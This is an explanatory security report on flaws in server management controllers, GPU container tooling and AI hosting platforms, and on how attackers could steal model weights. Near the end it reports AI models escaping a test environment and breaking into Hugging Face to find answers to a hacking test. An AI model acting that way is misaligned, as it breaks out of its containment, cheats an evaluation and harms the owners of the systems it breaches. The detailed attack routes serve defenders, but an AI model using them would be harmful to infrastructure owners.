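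Farmer's work in 2013 also covered two weaknesses that operators can turn off: an option that disables authentication, so that a username is enough to log in, and logins with an empty username. In 2026 Moore scanned 40,634 internet addresses that answered IPMI requests. About half listed the no-authentication option, but only 697 completed a session that way, so a scanner that reads only the list of options would greatly overstate the problem. Empty-username logins were more common, and 7,614 devices accepted them.

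### How long a password lasts

If there are N possible passwords and an attacker can test r guesses a second, trying them all takes

t = N / r seconds,

and on average the attacker finds the right one in half that time. For a random password of n capital letters, N = 26ⁿ, so each additional letter multiplies the time by 26.

Supermicro gives each new server its own factory password, printed on a sticker. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes how Lava, an Israeli security company, tested this format of ten capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities in about an hour, which works out to roughly 39 billion guesses a second.

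At the same rate, 11 random letters would last 26 hours, 12 letters about four weeks, and 16 letters around 35,000 years. The factory password format for HPE's iLO is shorter, and Lava estimated that it would last 32 seconds. A unique password on every server prevents an attacker from using one stolen password everywhere, but it doesn't help much if the attacker can work out each one in an hour.

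The formula applies only to random passwords. If Marrowby's administrator had chosen a 16-letter phrase that appears in a public list of leaked passwords, an attacker would crack it in well under a second.

### Lava's scan of May 2026

Lava searched for BMCs on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. On May 6, 2026, it found 36,872 addresses that offered IPMI, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. Of the total, 24,650 sent Lava's researchers a password hash before any login.

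The researchers then tested common passwords against the hashes on their own computers. A password matched the hash for an empty username on 6,240 BMCs, and the hash for a named account, such as an administrator's, on another 2,340. Together these make up about 35% of the BMCs that sent a hash.

Lava did not try to log in. That was the responsible choice, but it leaves some doubt about the larger number, because an account with an empty name may be disabled or have no rights even if its password is easy to guess. The 2,340 named accounts are better evidence of BMCs that an attacker could take over with a word list.

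Some of the exposed machines belonged to companies that rent out GPUs. BTW Media reports that Lava recovered the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at one such provider, which had left the passwords unchanged and the port open. The provider later fixed the problem. Two systems are too few to show how common this is among GPU providers, but the lapse matters because these companies run expensive servers for many customers. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider changing its password policy for future hardware.

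Factory passwords also remain in use inside company networks, where outside researchers can't scan. Moore recovered factory passwords for 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations, and only six of those controllers were on the public internet. Nearly all of the 694 were iLO 4, an older generation. About one in 12 of the iLO 4 controllers he could test still had its factory password.

### A false address in AMI's firmware

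In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to more than a dozen server manufacturers. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the password check, so even a long password doesn't protect against it.

MegaRAC accepts Redfish requests from the network and, over an internal channel, from the server's own operating system, and it can accept the latter without a login. It told the two apart by an address in a request header. The BMC's web server added the true address after anything the sender had already written in that header, but the check read only the first part. An outsider could therefore write in the internal channel's address and be treated as the server itself. Milvus's proxy had a similar flaw, because it relied on a value that the sender could set.

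Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the company's researchers used the flaw to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670, a server built for eight GPUs. They also confirmed the flaw in firmware from Asus and, by reading the code, in a device from ASRock Rack.

The flaw has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, if the BMC is on the internet, and 9.6 if an attacker can reach it only from a neighbouring network. Eclypsium found only about 1,000 potentially vulnerable devices on the internet, so most of the danger was probably inside data centres, where one compromised machine may be able to reach hundreds of BMCs.

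AMI released a patch when the flaw became public, but patches for BMC firmware go first to the server manufacturers. Each manufacturer builds and tests an update for its own servers, and customers then have to take machines out of service to install it. HPE and Lenovo had published their notices by the time of Eclypsium's report.

This was the second flaw in AMI's MegaRAC that let attackers get past the login with a false header. Eclypsium had reported the first in 2023. AMI's patch fixed that one, and Eclypsium could not determine whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or from a change elsewhere in the code.

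In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw. On June 25, 2025, CISA added it to its KEV catalogue, the first BMC flaw on the list. But attackers had broken into BMCs well before then. Moore cites a ransomware campaign in 2018 and malware that had been in HPE controllers since about 2020, so the KEV catalogue doesn't reliably show when attacks on BMCs began.

### runZero's search for new flaws

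HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, wrote some of the first tools for testing IPMI in 2013. In 2026 he examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. His team unpacked the firmware, translated it back into readable code and used language models to search it for mistakes. The team then tried to refute each suspected flaw, first in emulated devices and then on nine physical servers.

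The work took about a month and 38 billion language-model tokens, half of them to measure how many real devices had each flaw. In one comparison, Moore gave eight models the same piece of HPE code and tracked 12 possible faults. All eight models reported the same six faults, including the 2013 hash leak, but two others were each found by only one model. Some models exaggerated faults, so he checked every entry against the code himself.

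The team confirmed 123 findings, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity. According to Moore's slides, the findings cover 31 vendors, and the 35 advisories he had drafted cover eight. Some news reports instead attribute all 123 findings to eight vendors.

Most of the 123 flaws require a login, but Moore also found four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that give administrator rights to an attacker who has no login. Several of these chains exploit BMCs that don't enforce the order or the rules of the IPMI handshake. The table describes the main types, based on accounts by Moore and Network World.

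| Fault | What the BMC does wrong | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Accepts the client's proof although no username came first, and checks it against data left in memory | A session without the password |
| Confused modes | Starts a session in one authentication mode and continues it with values meant for another | A session without the password |
| Built-in key | Checks the proof against a fixed key in the firmware instead of the user's password | A session under another user's name |
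| Relabelled session | Lets someone change which account an open session belongs to | Administrator rights from a limited account |
| Optional protection | Accepts unsigned, unencrypted commands after both sides have agreed to sign and encrypt | Commands in someone else's session |

To add a command to someone else's session, an attacker also needs the session's number. Some BMCs generate each number by adding 16 to the previous one. About 16% of the devices in Moore's internet scan, including decoys, used predictable or fixed session numbers.

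One of the built-in keys came from an attempt to fix the 2013 problem. Supermicro added a mode to stop its BMCs from leaking password hashes, but the mode relied on a password hardcoded in the firmware. Anyone who extracted that password could use it to log in.

Turning IPMI off would not remove all of the new flaws. TechSpot describes a flaw in HPE's iLO that lets an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in, through SSH, a separate text-based login service. Moore also found flaws in the web interfaces that serve Redfish, including one that gives full control without a login. Redfish answered at about twice as many internet addresses as IPMI did. He still recommends using only Redfish, because this removes most of the attack surface. But Redfish needs patches and a restricted network as much as IPMI does, as the AMI flaw also showed.

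### Shared code in OpenBMC

OpenBMC is the basis of the BMC firmware in Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField network cards (which have their own processors), and machines from Intel, Google and other large operators. A flaw in its login code can therefore appear in all of these products.

Moore found that if a client requested a nonexistent privilege level during the handshake, OpenBMC failed to load the user's password and used a default key from its source code instead. OpenBMC is open source, so the key is public and an attacker could compute a valid proof for any user.

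OpenBMC's login had failed before. In 2021 Google's security researchers reported that crafted IPMI messages could bypass the login in OpenBMC 2.9 and give full control of the system, according to Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296*. That flaw also scored 10.0. Moore says it was the only published flaw in IPMI's protocol code between 2013 and his own work. A month of searching then found many more, which suggests that few people had looked before.

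Shared code also has advantages. One repair in OpenBMC can fix every product built on it, though each manufacturer still has to add the repair to its own firmware, as with AMI's repairs. Outsiders can also read OpenBMC's code without extracting it from a chip.

### How many devices an attacker could take over

Moore measured the share of devices that an attacker could take over without cracking a password, both on the public internet and in a sample of runZero customer networks. He reported different figures at two conferences in the same week.

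| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hat: flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Black Hat: with the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| DEF CON: flaws known before | 8% | 12% |
| DEF CON: with the new flaws | 21% | 30% |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well on the shares with the new flaws, but differ more on the shares before them. At DEF CON, Moore also counted default and weak passwords as trivial to exploit, which probably explains most of the difference. Neither set includes devices that only leaked a hash. In the Black Hat figures, those made up 18.6% of devices on the internet and 47.4% of devices on internal networks.

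The public and internal figures are not directly comparable, because the public ones include honeypots, which are decoy devices. In one scan pass, Moore's software classified 27,796 of the devices on the internet, or 22%, as honeypots. It did not test them for flaws but kept them in the total. Excluding roughly that many honeypots raises the public share presented at Black Hat from 22.9% to about 29%, the same as on internal networks. Internal networks still look much worse for hash leaks after this correction.

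The data on internal networks came from a sample of one company's customers, who knew enough about the problem to buy a scanning product. Other organisations could be in better or worse condition. The internal figures are more relevant to Marrowby because none of its BMCs should be on the internet.

### Why the published counts differ

News reports in the summer of 2026 gave differing counts of exposed BMCs, including 36,872, about 51,000, and more than 86,000. These counts come from different methods and don't all measure the same thing.

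| Count | What had to answer | How the researchers found it | Devices that gave a hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,872 (Lava) | IPMI | Shodan search on May 6 | 24,650 |
| 40,634 (Moore, one pass) | IPMI | Own probes of addresses from 79 types of Shodan search | 24,129 |
| 50,945 (Moore, another pass) | IPMI | Shodan searches plus IPMI probes of the whole IPv4 internet | 23,288 |
| More than 86,000 (Moore, in TechSpot) | Any management service | Internet-wide scan | Not comparable |

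The highest count includes BMCs that offer only a web page or Redfish. The other counts cover only IPMI, and Moore's wider search found more of those devices than Lava's did. Lava's count may also include some decoys, which Moore's software detects and skips. Each figure counts internet addresses at a particular time, and one address is not necessarily one server.

The number of devices that leaked a hash is much more stable, at 23,000 to 25,000 in every scan. Their share of IPMI devices falls from 67% in Lava's scan to 46% in Moore's widest one only because the total grows, so the count is a more useful measure of this weakness than the percentage.

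TechSpot also reports that as many as 75,000 BMCs were vulnerable to the hash leak. That figure is almost certainly too high, because only devices that respond to IPMI can leak a hash this way, and no scan found more than about 51,000 of them. Moore cites a 2013 survey that found around 100,000 exposed controllers, so the number has probably fallen since, although the methods differed.

### Which of the 2026 flaws have fixes

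Several manufacturers have patched BMC flaws that became public in 2026. One of the most serious, CVE-2026-20093 (score 9.8), was in Cisco's IMC. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, the password-change function handled requests incorrectly, so an outsider could set a new password for any user, including an administrator. Network World's *Cisco fixes critical IMC auth bypass present in many products* (2026) reports that Cisco had released patches by April 2.

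In July Supermicro published a firmware update for CVE-2026-3821, which lets a logged-in user run code on the BMC. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* gives the vulnerability a score of 8.8.

IBM has fixed flaws in the version of OpenBMC that its Power servers use. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-7868* describes one that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. IBM (2026) released an update on July 21, probably for this flaw, and told customers to check afterwards that their BMC accounts were as intended. The check matters because an update does not remove an administrator account that an attacker has already created.

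A second IBM flaw let outsiders disrupt the BMC's web interface. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* recommends firmware FW1110.20 or newer. But Enginsight lists FW1110.20 among the versions with the read-only account flaw, so installing exactly that version would fix the web interface flaw but leave the more serious one.

In August Network World described Moore's findings as largely unpatched, and he left part of his DEF CON talk out of the published slides while vendors worked on fixes. On September 15, todb (2026) disclosed the authentication and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code on runZero's behalf in *Lights Out*. A disclosed flaw may still be unpatched, because runZero will publish flaws as the vendors' deadlines expire, according to its *Lights Out BMC Research*. Administrators of OpenBMC-based servers should therefore ask the manufacturer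 which firmware version fixes the login, and turn IPMI off until they have installed it.

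## What control of a management controller gives over the server

The weights, prompts and training data are on the server itself, so an attacker with administrator rights on its BMC must still get into the server to reach them. Most ways of doing this from the BMC are ordinary features that administrators need for repairs, so no update will remove them.

### From the BMC into the server

Moore catalogued 1,294 IPMI commands, from 19 vendors, that affect the server. Some operate the console or restart the machine. Others change the boot settings, and a smaller group directly accesses the processor, memory or firmware.

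The console is the simplest route. An attacker can watch everything an administrator does there, and Eclypsium's *BMC&C* explains that security software on the server cannot distinguish the attacker's typing from the administrator's. If someone has left a session open on the console, the attacker can use it immediately. If the screen shows a login prompt, the attacker needs a password or has to restart the server.

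An attacker who restarts the server can interrupt the start-up and change the boot options so that Linux opens a command line without asking for a password. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* (Soler and Waisman, 2018) describes this method for Dell servers. Soler and Waisman prefer a second method, in which the server boots from a disk image that the BMC presents as a virtual CD. The image can install a backdoor in the server's own operating system. They call both methods "very noisy" because the server goes down. At Marrowby, the claims handlers would lose their assistant for several minutes, though an administrator might take this for an ordinary crash.

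The BMC can also replace the server's start-up firmware or change its settings. The new firmware runs at the next restart, before the operating system loads and before anyone enters a disk passphrase, so it could record the passphrase. On some Dell servers, the BMC also supplies small disk volumes, and the server's processor runs their contents before the operating system starts. According to Moore, this is by design, and an attacker who controls the BMC can choose what the volumes contain.

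The quietest route is direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes the server's memory without involving its operating system. HPE's iLO 4 has a 16-megabyte window onto that memory. Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes modified iLO 4 firmware that reads and writes the server's memory on request. In 2019 researchers used such access to recover the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from a server it had locked. Disk encryption does not protect against this access, because a running server keeps the disk's key in memory.

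This access is harder to get on many other servers. On Supermicro machines with common BMC chips, the attacker first has to change the BMC's protection settings and restart the server, according to Moore. The server can also block this access with an IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of memory each device may use.

| Route | Restart needed? | What an operator would see | Does disk encryption stop it? | Does memory encryption stop it? |
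|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and using the console | No | Possibly a remote session in the BMC's log | No, if the server is running | No |
| Changing boot options | Yes | An outage | Only if the disk stays locked | No |
| Booting from a supplied image | Yes | An outage | Yes, as long as the disk stays locked | No |
| Changing start-up firmware | Yes, to take effect | Nothing until the restart | Not reliably | Not reliably |
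| Reading memory directly | Not on iLO 4, but on some others | Nothing in the operating system | No | Depends on the type |

The entries on encryption are mostly inferences from how these protections work. Many servers unlock their disks automatically so they can restart unattended, which may help an attacker who has only changed the boot options. Some kinds of memory encryption protect only against someone removing the memory chips, and still decrypt data for devices inside the server. Confidential computing, which keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted even from the rest of the server, should prevent a BMC from reading it. Moore does not report testing either kind of memory encryption.

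An attacker can cause damage more easily. Eclypsium describes a compromised BMC that shuts the server down every few seconds and locks administrators out of the tool they would normally use to recover it. Other researchers destroyed two Intel processors by using altered BMC firmware to raise the voltage to 2.84 volts, when the specification was 1.52.

### NVIDIA's study of BMC firmware

In August 2023 NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team presented a study of AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which it had found in NVIDIA hardware (DEF CON, *Breaking BMC*, 2023). Working from a firmware image without the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

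One exploit needed no login. The firmware copied data from a login attempt into a fixed-size buffer without checking the data's length, so an attacker could overwrite adjacent memory and run code on the BMC. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that this was not difficult, because the firmware lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as randomising where programs sit in memory.

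Other flaws required a BMC login but then allowed access well beyond what the account should have had. The firmware kept its user accounts in a Redis database, with encrypted passwords and the decryption keys stored together. The team queried this database through an API and recovered every password. It also used another API to switch on a hidden file-download feature, then exploited a further flaw to download protected system files.

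The team used the BMC's remote console to change the server's boot options and got a command line on the server without any of its passwords. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was already off, but the team showed that they could have turned it off by writing directly to the chip that holds the server's firmware settings. The server's disk was unencrypted, so the team could read its files.

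AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers, but the route through the console and boot options still works.

### The GPU board's own controller

In many AI servers, eight GPUs share a board with its own small controller, which NVIDIA calls the HGX Management Controller (HMC). Administrators usually reach it through the server's BMC. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, administrators update the GPU board in a DGX B300 server by sending one firmware package to the BMC, whichever part of the board needs the update. Dell's *PowerEdge* describes a similar arrangement for H100 boards, but the board disappears from the BMC's inventory when the server is off, so the update fails.

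The two controllers have separate administrator accounts, and NVIDIA treats unauthorised movement from one to the other as a vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes such a flaw in eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. An administrator of the server's BMC could gain administrator access to the HMC, and might then run code or tamper with data. Six months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) described the same kind of flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Both records list information disclosure as a possible result, but neither mentions the contents of GPU memory, which holds the model's weights during use.

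Other accelerators have similar controllers. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers three flaws in the controller on AMD's MI300X. The flaws could crash services or corrupt data. Larger systems contain more controllers. Lenovo's *Management options* lists separate management interfaces for the compute trays, network switches and power shelves of a single GB300 rack. An administrator who updates only the servers' BMCs will miss some of these.

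### From the server to its BMC, and on to other BMCs

An attacker can also start on the server and take over its BMC, for example by adding an account through the internal channel.

A hardware weakness from 2019, nicknamed Pantsdown, gave the server even deeper access to the BMC. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) explains that two widely used BMC chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, contained internal bridges through which software on the server could read and write all of the BMC's memory. ASPEED included them partly so that developers could recover a BMC with broken firmware, and several were on by default. An attacker could use them to copy or replace the BMC's firmware, or change its administrator password while it was running.

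The BMC's firmware can turn the bridges off, but each manufacturer had to do this in its own products. Moore writes that affected hardware continued to ship for years, and Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers Still Vulnerable to Pantsdown* describes an exploit for servers from one manufacturer that had not turned them off. Pantsdown let a server access its BMC's memory, whereas on iLO 4 the BMC could access the server's memory.

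Soler and Waisman showed that an attacker with access to a Dell server's operating system could install an older, vulnerable version of the baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware without a BMC login, then exploit the old flaw. Running the newest firmware therefore didn't prevent the attack. The researchers then used that BMC to connect to the management network and break into an HP server's BMC.

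Companies often divide their ordinary networks into zones but connect all their BMCs to one management network. Marrowby's web server and its inference server might be on separate networks with a strict firewall between them. If their BMCs can reach each other, an intruder on the web server could move to its BMC, then to the inference server's BMC, and from there into the inference server. Marrowby's rule that only one workstation has a route to the management network would not stop this, because the intruder would already be inside that network.

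### Servers that change customers

A customer who rents a whole physical server can attack its baseboard management controller (BMC) without first breaking into anything, and the next customer to rent the server gets the same BMC.

In 2018 Eclypsium tested whether changes to a BMC survived when IBM's SoftLayer cloud passed a server from one customer to another, and named the problem Cloudborne. The researchers rented a server, noted its serial number, and added a BMC user. They also changed one bit in a comment in the BMC's firmware, a harmless change that was easy to recognise. They returned the server, then rented machines from another account until they got the same one back. IBM's clean-up had removed the extra user but left the altered firmware in place. The BMC's log and root password were also unchanged.

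IBM called the problem low in severity, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating seems more accurate, since a malicious customer could have replaced the harmless bit with a backdoor to spy on everyone who used the server afterwards. According to The Register (2019), IBM responded by erasing BMC logs and generating new passwords between customers, and had found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. Eclypsium acknowledged that IBM appeared to be dealing with it.

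There is much less public information about current practice. Moore does not name the providers that turn off the internal channel, or describe what they do between customers. Turning it off removes the easiest route, but would not close hardware routes such as Pantsdown's bridges. If Marrowby rented GPU servers, it should ask whether the provider also reinstalls and checks the firmware on the BMC and the GPU board's controller before each new customer.

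### Why reinstalling the system does not remove altered firmware

Administrators usually respond to a suspected intrusion by erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Neither this nor replacing the disk removes malicious code from the BMC's firmware, which is stored on a separate memory chip on the motherboard.

Updating the BMC's firmware may not remove an intruder. The BMC carries out its own update and reports its own version number, so a compromised one can fake both. Even a genuine update may leave the intruder's changes in place. Soler and Waisman found that a scheduled task they had placed in a Dell BMC's writable storage survived firmware updates.

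Attackers have used this kind of persistence on real servers. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malicious code it had found in the iLO firmware of HPE servers in several investigations since 2020. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the attackers set it to erase the servers' disks repeatedly, so that a reinstalled system would also be wiped after a while. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update and displayed a false success message with the new version number.

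The attackers had overlooked HPE's redesign of the login page, so an infected iLO showed a new version number on a page with the old design, as Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains. Amnpardaz did not identify the attackers or establish how they got in. They might have exploited an old flaw in iLO or got in through the server's operating system.

HPE (2022) told a customer that it had patched the flaw in iLO 4 in 2017 and that the next generation, iLO 5, was not affected. But according to Eclypsium, an attacker may be able to install an older, vulnerable version of iLO 5's firmware.

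### Supermicro's signature check

Many BMCs accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which should prevent an attacker from installing their own. Supermicro needed a year and three rounds of fixes to make this check work properly.

A firmware file consists of several regions, such as the bootloader and the operating system's kernel. The file also contains a table that lists the regions covered by the signature. The BMC reads this table, joins the listed regions together and computes a hash of the result:

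h = H(r₁ ‖ r₂ ‖ … ‖ rₙ)

H is usually SHA-512, and r₁ to rₙ are the regions. The BMC then checks h against the manufacturer's signature.

The table came from the file being checked, so an attacker could move a genuine region to an unused part of the file, put malicious code in its old place and edit the table to point to the new location. The BMC would hash the same bytes as before and accept the signature. After installation, it would run the malicious code.

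NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw (CVE-2024-10237), and Supermicro published a fix in January 2025. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) reports that his colleagues at the firmware security company Binarly bypassed the fix by adding a second table ahead of the genuine one (CVE-2025-7937). They also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Those products have a hardware root of trust, which is meant to guarantee that only approved firmware runs, but the flaw defeated it because the BMC checked its bootloader at start-up but not its kernel.

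Supermicro released fixes for both flaws, but Binarly bypassed them. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined a third set of fixes, released in January 2026, and concluded that they work. He is still concerned that Supermicro signs firmware with the same keys, and that on one of the two boards he studied, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

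All these attacks require administrator access to the BMC, so their main use is to turn a temporary intrusion into a lasting one. CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-6198 when MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) appeared.

### Theft of weights and training data

Neither Moore's summary of known attacks on BMCs nor the published accounts of Cloudborne and iLOBleed include any theft of weights or training data. The idea that attackers could steal a model this way is an inference from steps that researchers have demonstrated separately.

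NVIDIA's team got from a BMC to a command line on the server and read an unencrypted disk. An attacker who did the same to Marrowby's inference server could copy any weights stored there, or use the server's credentials to fetch them from object storage. They would probably send the files out over the server's own fast network connection rather than through the BMC. These steps all use existing techniques, so we can be fairly confident that the attack would work for someone who can tolerate a restart.

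The evidence is weaker that control of a management controller allows theft that nobody notices. Researchers have demonstrated silent memory access on iLO 4, an old product, and they reached the server's main memory, not its GPUs. Moore also found that getting from the controller's firmware into the server was the hardest step in his own chains of flaws.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that thefts have not happened. Security software does not usually run on BMCs, and few tools inspect their firmware. Amnpardaz found iLOBleed on servers whose disks the attackers had erased. A thief who only copied files would have given the owner much less reason to look.

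## How a foothold spreads through containers, credentials and shared storage

The harm an attacker can do after taking over a queue, a gateway or a BMC depends on what they can reach from there. They often don't need to exploit another flaw, because the component already has passwords, shared files and network connections that give access to others.

### Routes that need no further flaw

Programs log in to each other with service credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that belong to a program rather than a person. Marrowby's inference server keeps one in a file and uses it to fetch weights from object storage. An intruder on the server can read the file and fetch the same weights, and the request will look in the storage logs like an ordinary one from the inference server. A model gateway is an extreme case because it holds the keys to every provider.

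On rented machines, a cloud role often replaces the stored password. The role applies to everything on the machine, so a program that only resizes photographs usually has the same rights as a training job on the same machine.

An intruder with write access to a shared folder can change a script or a model and wait for another machine to load it.

On a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, the intruder can also send commands to any component that doesn't require a login. Spreading was even easier for the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers, because they used Ray's own scheduler to deliver their malware to each machine.

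These routes are mostly normal features, so a scanner that looks for known CVEs will miss most of them.

### Why a GPU container needs a privileged helper

Many of these programs run in containers, which are groups of ordinary processes on a host machine. Linux gives the processes in a container their own view of the files, the network and other programs, and limits how much memory and processor time they can use. All containers on a host share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which usually makes it much harder to break out of.

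Each container starts from an image, a package that contains a program and the files it needs. Whoever builds the image decides what is in it. A container escape happens when code from the image gets past the container's limits and onto the host.

A program that uses a GPU needs access to the device and to libraries that match the host's driver. Whoever builds a container image can't know which driver the host will have, so software on the host has to add both when the container starts. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this.

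According to Wiz, the toolkit adds its own step to container start-up. This step runs on the host with the host's privileges, after the image's files are in place but before the container's restrictions have all taken effect. A privileged program therefore handles files that an attacker may have prepared.

Wiz had planned to test whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's data to another. Its researchers set that question aside when they saw how much the toolkit did on the host.

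### Two flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

CVE-2024-0132, which Wiz reported in September 2024, was a timing flaw. The toolkit attaches some of the image's own library files to a standard folder inside the container. It first checked that every file's location was inside the container, then attached the files one by one. But attaching one file could change where the next location led, so an attacker could prepare an image that passed the check and then made the toolkit attach the host's entire file system to the container.

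At first the attacker could only read the host's files. But those files include the socket administrators use to control the container software, and a socket accepts commands even in a read-only folder. The attacker could use it to start another container with full rights over the host. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists data tampering, denial of service and information theft among the possible results.

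NVIDIA released a fix on September 26, 2024, but its own security team found that it was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 closed the remaining gap (CVE-2025-23359). The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google tool that isolates containers more strictly, although the method for going from reading files to controlling the host did not work unchanged on some gVisor systems.

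CVE-2025-23266 was simpler. An image can contain environment variables, which are settings for the programs inside the container. One of the toolkit's start-up programs ran with administrator rights on the host and inherited these settings. Some of them determine which code a program loads when it starts, so an attacker could make the privileged program load code from the image. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* demonstrates this with an image defined in three lines. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15, 2025, and version 1.17.8 contains the fix.

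Both flaws mattered most to services that rent out shared GPUs. Marrowby's staff build their own images, so an attacker would have to tamper with one or persuade someone to run a malicious image. A GPU service accepts images from anyone who opens an account and may run them next to other customers' containers. Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable at several cloud providers, and at some of them an attacker could use it to take control of a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

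Wiz points out that a host can be at risk without being reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside a container image. This is a problem for administrators who set priorities the way CISA's 2026 order does, because internet exposure is one of its four factors. They would rank a GPU host with no public address lower, even if it constantly ran images from strangers.

Attackers may also be able to escape through the hardware. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that gained administrator rights on the host through a workstation GPU's memory, despite the card's error correction. Rowhammer attacks access some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. This attack applies to cards with GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and similar data-centre GPUs use a different type.

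### From an uploaded model to other customers' data

Wiz's researchers began studying services that run customers' models before they found the toolkit flaws. Their work on Hugging Face, published in 2024, needed no container escape of that kind. Wiz describes these steps:

1. The researchers added code to a copy of GPT-2, an old language model, in pickle format. They uploaded it as a private model and asked it a question. Hugging Face's servers loaded the model, and the code ran.
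2. The code was in a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. From there, the researchers could query the host's metadata service and get the host's cloud role.
3. They could exchange that role for a Kubernetes login, but only if they knew the cluster's name. Their guesses failed. However, the role also let them list the company's machines, and a label on the machines gave the name.
4. The login had the rights of a host in the cluster. The researchers used it to list the containers and read stored secrets, which could have led to other customers' models.

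Steps 2 and 3 relied on default settings that Wiz had often seen in other companies' clusters. Wiz recommends a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service.

The researchers also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. The container that ran an application was well isolated, but the one that built it was not. From the build container, they could reach an internal store of container images shared by many customers and overwrite any image in it. An attacker could have added code to other people's applications this way.

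Hugging Face fixed the problems and tightened the isolation between the environments where models run. It kept supporting pickle because many people still use it, but scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones. At the time of the study, Hugging Face would still run a model that its scanner had marked as dangerous, so customers' safety depended on the isolation.

Replicate, a similar service, had closed some of these routes. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers' container there had no Kubernetes login and no special rights on the host. But it shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that had already logged in to a Redis queue over an unencrypted connection. The researchers inserted their own commands into the Redis connection, so they didn't need the password.

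The queue held requests from many customers. The researchers picked a request from another account of their own and changed the address where Replicate sent updates about it. They received the prompt and the answer, and showed they could alter the answer. Replicate fixed the flaw soon after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and no customer data was lost.

Replicate's first repair closed one route to the queue, but all customers still depended on that queue, and Wiz's researchers later reached it by another route. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how they used CVE-2024-0132 to escape to the host, where they found the queue's password. They used the same flaw on DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, where the host's files contained a login for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines. That login gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

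*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by the security-testing company Praetorian, describes a simulated attack on an unnamed machine-learning platform. The testers started with a free trial account and deployed a model that accepted a web address as an input, fetched code from that address and ran it. They then installed remote-control software and found that the container could connect to the provider's internal services and databases.

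The provider had put customers' containers on a network with a route to its own systems, so the testers reached those systems without stolen credentials or a container escape. Praetorian does not report what, if anything, it read from those databases, so its list of possible thefts is a judgement based on the access it had, not something it demonstrated.

A customer can also let an attacker in by accident. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how a poisoned public model, once a company deploys it on Google's Vertex AI, could copy out the company's other models and LoRA adapters. Adapters are small, so they are much quicker to steal than a full set of weights.

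### The same route in a real intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed much the same steps as Wiz's study two years earlier, but began with a malicious dataset instead of a model. Hugging Face reports that the dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then took control of the host, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The 2024 repairs were to the areas where models run.

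Hugging Face did not know at first who was responsible for the breach. OpenAI later revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* (Shivam) reports that the models were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skills. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that held those answers. This narrow access may reflect what the models were looking for more than what the credentials would have let them reach.

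### Marrowby as an attack graph

An attack graph is a way to reason about such routes before anyone uses them. It is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes, here Marrowby's components, and E is a set of edges, or arrows between them. An edge from u to v means that control of u gives access to v. An attacker who starts at one node can reach another if a path of edges leads there.

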